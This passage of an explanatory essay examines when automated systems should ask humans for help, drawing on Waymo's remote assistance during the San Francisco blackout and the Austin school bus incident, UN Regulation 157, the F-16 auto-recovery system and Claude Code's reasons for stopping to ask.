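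When the stakes were low, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than human participants did. That may be justified, since a person's boredom can reasonably count against handing them a task. But the experiment gave the models the two accuracies that an agent would normally have to estimate, and none of the models was judging its own work.

The downside of asking also depends on what else the person has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers two coding agents that need help from the same person at the same time. One is building a daily sales report and has to find out which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and has to find out whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent could search for its answer instead, and if the search succeeded, the person would be free to help the other.

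The paper proves that once an agent has done everything it can without the answer, the best choice between asking a person and searching again depends on how many searches have failed. An agent with other work left may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. Asking sooner saves the agent time but adds to the person's workload, so the person may take longer to answer the other agent.

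## Handing over in deployed systems

When two coding agents share one helper, at most one has to wait. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had about 70 people on duty to help its 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). A company with a fleet like this has to decide in advance when a car should ask for help and what it should do if nobody answers.

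### How a robotaxi asks for help

The software in a Waymo car starts each exchange with a remote worker by sending a question, and the workers do not watch the cars as they drive. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern, where the question might be which lane the cones close. The worker sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video before answering. In harder situations, the worker can tell the car which lane to use or propose a path for it. The car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout, keeps working on the question while it waits, and can reject the answer.

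The human therefore answers one question in a case, and the car handles the rest. This is closer to learning to ask, in which a system adds a human's contribution to its own information, than to learning to defer. Tesla's workers can go further and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies that run automated vehicles.

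Markey had asked the companies how often their vehicles need help, and all seven refused to give a figure. In a letter published with the replies of the truck company Aurora (2026) and others, Waymo called the number a trade secret. Waymo also explained why a raw count would be hard to interpret. Its software sometimes requests confirmation when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. A request is therefore weak evidence that the car would have made a mistake without help.

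The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often people answer. Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips a week, or roughly 2,400 an hour. If each answer took a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or about 3.5 per trip. The true figure is probably much lower, since no company would plan to keep every worker busy all the time, but the published numbers don't show how much lower.

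### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

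In a later filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) described how the trouble developed. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

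Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the company's cars spent some time in the affected area. The company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes by these cars under the regulator's definition, which covers stops where a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. The company had at first refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, again calling the number a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

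According to the city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The Voice of San Francisco reported that one manager spent 53 minutes on hold.

A backlog like this can build up quickly even when demand only slightly exceeds capacity. Suppose 70 workers take 30 seconds per answer, so they can answer 140 requests a minute, and a blackout raises demand from 100 requests a minute to 160. The queue then grows by 20 a minute. After 55 minutes, 1,100 requests are waiting, and a new one takes nearly eight minutes to reach a worker. (These are not Waymo's figures.) A stopped car may also block others and make them ask for help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis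 were blocking other robotaxis, and suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral.

The cars seem to have applied the full rule with a value of c that was right for an ordinary day. Suppose a car judges correctly whether it can cross a dark junction 98% of the time, and a remote worker does so 99.5% of the time. The human advantage is 0.015. If a reply takes a few seconds and the delay counts as 0.001 errors, the car should ask. If the reply takes eight minutes and the car blocks a junction while it waits, the delay might count as 0.05 errors, and the car should use its own judgement or pull over. Both s and h are the same in the two cases, but c depends on how many other cars are asking, which a car can't observe from the junction.

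Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service sooner. The record largely supports him, although the software's cautious rule for requesting help also contributed. The cars had handled dark signals for hours, so many of the later requests were probably unnecessary. But no one has published figures on how often the remote workers' answers differed from what the cars would have done, so the human advantage cannot be estimated from the blackout.

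Waymo's main fix gives the cars some of the information they lacked. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, which makes cars there less likely to ask about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also alerts staff, so they can respond sooner. Both changes apply only to requests about dark signals. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could make hundreds of cars ask about rubble or closed roads.

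Other companies described more general protections in their letters to Markey. Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of cars in service. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. The letters describe what these systems should do, and neither company had to rely on them in San Francisco that evening at anything near Waymo's scale.

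### The school bus in Austin

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a sensible query, received a prompt reply and, by following it, illegally passed a school bus that was loading students. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

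At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The street has two lanes each way and no barrier down the middle, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

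The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

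The software had recognised at the right moment that it was uncertain, and staff were available to answer, but the person who answered misjudged the signal. One wrong answer doesn't show that asking was a mistake, since remote workers may still be right about such signals more often than the car.

The incident also raises the question of how much weight the car should give a remote worker's answer. Suppose the software put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and workers are right 98% of the time whether the signals are on or off. A "no" is 49 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so it reduces the odds that they are active from 9 to 1 to about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%. That is far too high to drive past a bus that may be loading children. If a second worker also says no, and the two make errors independently, the probability falls to about 0.4%. The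 real gain would be smaller, because a second worker looking at the same unclear video might repeat the mistake. Still, when an answer contradicts the car's own estimate and an error would be serious, the car should ask again, since the only drawback is a few more seconds at a standstill.

All seven companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable when the car has its own evidence that the advice is unsafe. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. In Austin, the car asked for help because it was uncertain what the signals were doing, so it had less evidence with which to check the reply.

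Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the error. Delay seems an unlikely cause, because the bus stood with its signals on while several cars went past, and an image a fraction of a second old would have shown the same scene. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its workers in the United States. Its workers in the Philippines hold local licences, but the worker in this case was in Michigan. The investigators have not yet determined why the worker answered as they did.

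Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update how their software behaves around school buses. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents they knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo said it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

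### Limits fixed beforehand

An organisation can partly avoid having to estimate s and h in each case by deciding beforehand the conditions in which a system may operate. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain, which might include certain streets, a maximum speed and certain kinds of weather. Waymo describes its cars as having Level 4 automation, which means they do all the driving within such limits and must be able to stop safely without a human driver.

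UN Regulation 157 applies this approach to cars that still have a driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. They may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The first version, which took effect in 2021, set a maximum speed of 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h.

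The system must recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and prompt the driver to take over. When the change can be foreseen, as with a motorway exit, the prompt has to come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. When the change is unexpected, as with roadworks missing from the system's map, the prompt has to come as soon as the system detects it. A driver who ignores the prompt normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to slow down and stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

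The regulation also requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available, for example by checking that they are in the seat, belted and awake. These checks rule out cases in which h is close to zero, but they don't estimate how well the driver will do. Ten seconds is much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in one simulator study needed to steer steadily again.

Fixed limits are practical because the system only has to detect a few conditions that engineers have chosen, such as its speed or the type of road. It doesn't have to recognise every kind of unfamiliar case, which no method can learn to do without further assumptions. Regulators can also inspect the limits before anyone is at risk. But a limit treats all the cases on each side of it alike, so a system that must hand over in heavy rain will do so even when it drives better in the rain than the driver does.

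Unusual events can also happen inside the limits. San Francisco's streets were still within the area approved for Waymo's cars when the lights went out, and Austin's approved streets include those where school buses stop. In both cities, the cars' software had to detect that something was wrong.

A car's behaviour while it waits for remote help affects whether the limits provide real protection. Smith argues that the car fits the definition of Level 4 if it moves safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits. If it just pauses in a lane of moving traffic, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 might be a better description. Level 3 covers systems that depend on a person to take over when the system reaches its limits, including those under Regulation 157.

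### Acting when the human has no time left

The F-16 fighter has had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. It passes control in the opposite direction, from the human to the machine, without estimating the human's skill. The system compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up hard. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

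Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second and the manoeuvre needs 600 metres of height, including a safety margin. At 1,000 metres, the pilot has two seconds to begin pulling up, but at 650 metres only a quarter of a second remains. A pilot who has not begun to react by then is very unlikely to do so in time, however skilled, so the decision to take over depends only on whether the system's own manoeuvre will probably work.

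Waiting until the last moment also means the system almost never acts when the pilot has the situation under control. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would be tempted to switch off a system that took over during a normal manoeuvre. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a hard turn. It didn't have to detect that the student was unconscious, because it would have done the same for a pilot who was awake and looking the wrong way.

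This works because a computer can calculate the point past which a plane can no longer avoid hitting the ground, but a diagnosis or a loan decision has no such point. The method also can't simply be reversed for a system that hands cases to people, because a machine can act in a fraction of a second while a person needs time to understand the case. A car that waited until the last moment to hand control to its driver would do so when h was lowest.

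### When coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents have much more time to ask for help than cars do, and their users can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined when its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped during real work. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

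| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To obtain missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

All of these reasons for stopping concern the user's preferences, missing information or permission. None is that the user would do the work better, although that could be an unstated reason for some of the stops. For example, an agent that offers two designs may be unable to judge which is better, or it may be able to judge but still leave the choice to the person it affects.

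The agent asks more questions on complex tasks, which shows that it responds to difficulty or ambiguity, but not that it asks at the right times. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before acting, may affect how often it stops. The figures also depend on Claude's own classification of the sessions and describe models from late 2025 and early 2026, which are now old.

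User interruptions provide a little evidence about the questions the agent failed to ask. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases, the agent could have asked for the information first, but in others nothing available to it indicated that anything was missing.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with long experience. Interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's messages. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every action. This is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may have differed from the others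 at the start. Relying on users to watch for problems also makes the record of interruptions depend on how closely they watch, since they don't interrupt for errors they don't notice.

### Cases in which the system did not ask

Records of requests for help similarly leave out the cases in which a system should have asked but did not notice a reason to. Suppose two fleets of cars each send 900 justified requests in a month, but the first needed help in 1,000 situations and the second in 9,000. The first fleet asked in 90% of these situations and the second in 10%, yet their request logs look the same.

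Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had substantially reduced the number of requests for human help per mile. That may well be true, but the rate would also fall if the software became more confident without becoming more accurate. Waymo would need evidence other than the requests themselves to tell which had happened.

In Austin, some of that evidence came from cameras on school buses, which record vehicles passing the bus's stop arm. The school district could therefore document violations by Waymo's cars whether or not the cars had requested help. It reported 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. For most of these incidents, it is unclear from the published accounts whether the car requested help. If it did not, the software may have been confident and wrong, and the error would not appear in Waymo's log of requests.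 Few other traffic situations have a camera dedicated to recording a particular mistake.

Crash records are another outside source. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about average performance, but it doesn't show when a human would have done better. Most missed questions also don't end in a crash. The car in Austin didn't hit anyone, and without the bus's cameras the incident might never have been discovered.

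To find cases where a car should have asked a remote worker a question but didn't, a company could have people review randomly chosen drives. This takes a lot of work when such cases are rare. If they happen once in every 100,000 miles, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of finding even one. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 15,000 hours of video. They would then have to establish what a remote worker who didn't know how the drive turned out would have answered.

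Requests for help are also hard for reviewers to judge. Waymo said in its filing on the blackout that without an expert's review of each stop, it can't always be certain that a car needed the help it received. A car that waited for a worker's answer before driving on might have crossed safely without it.
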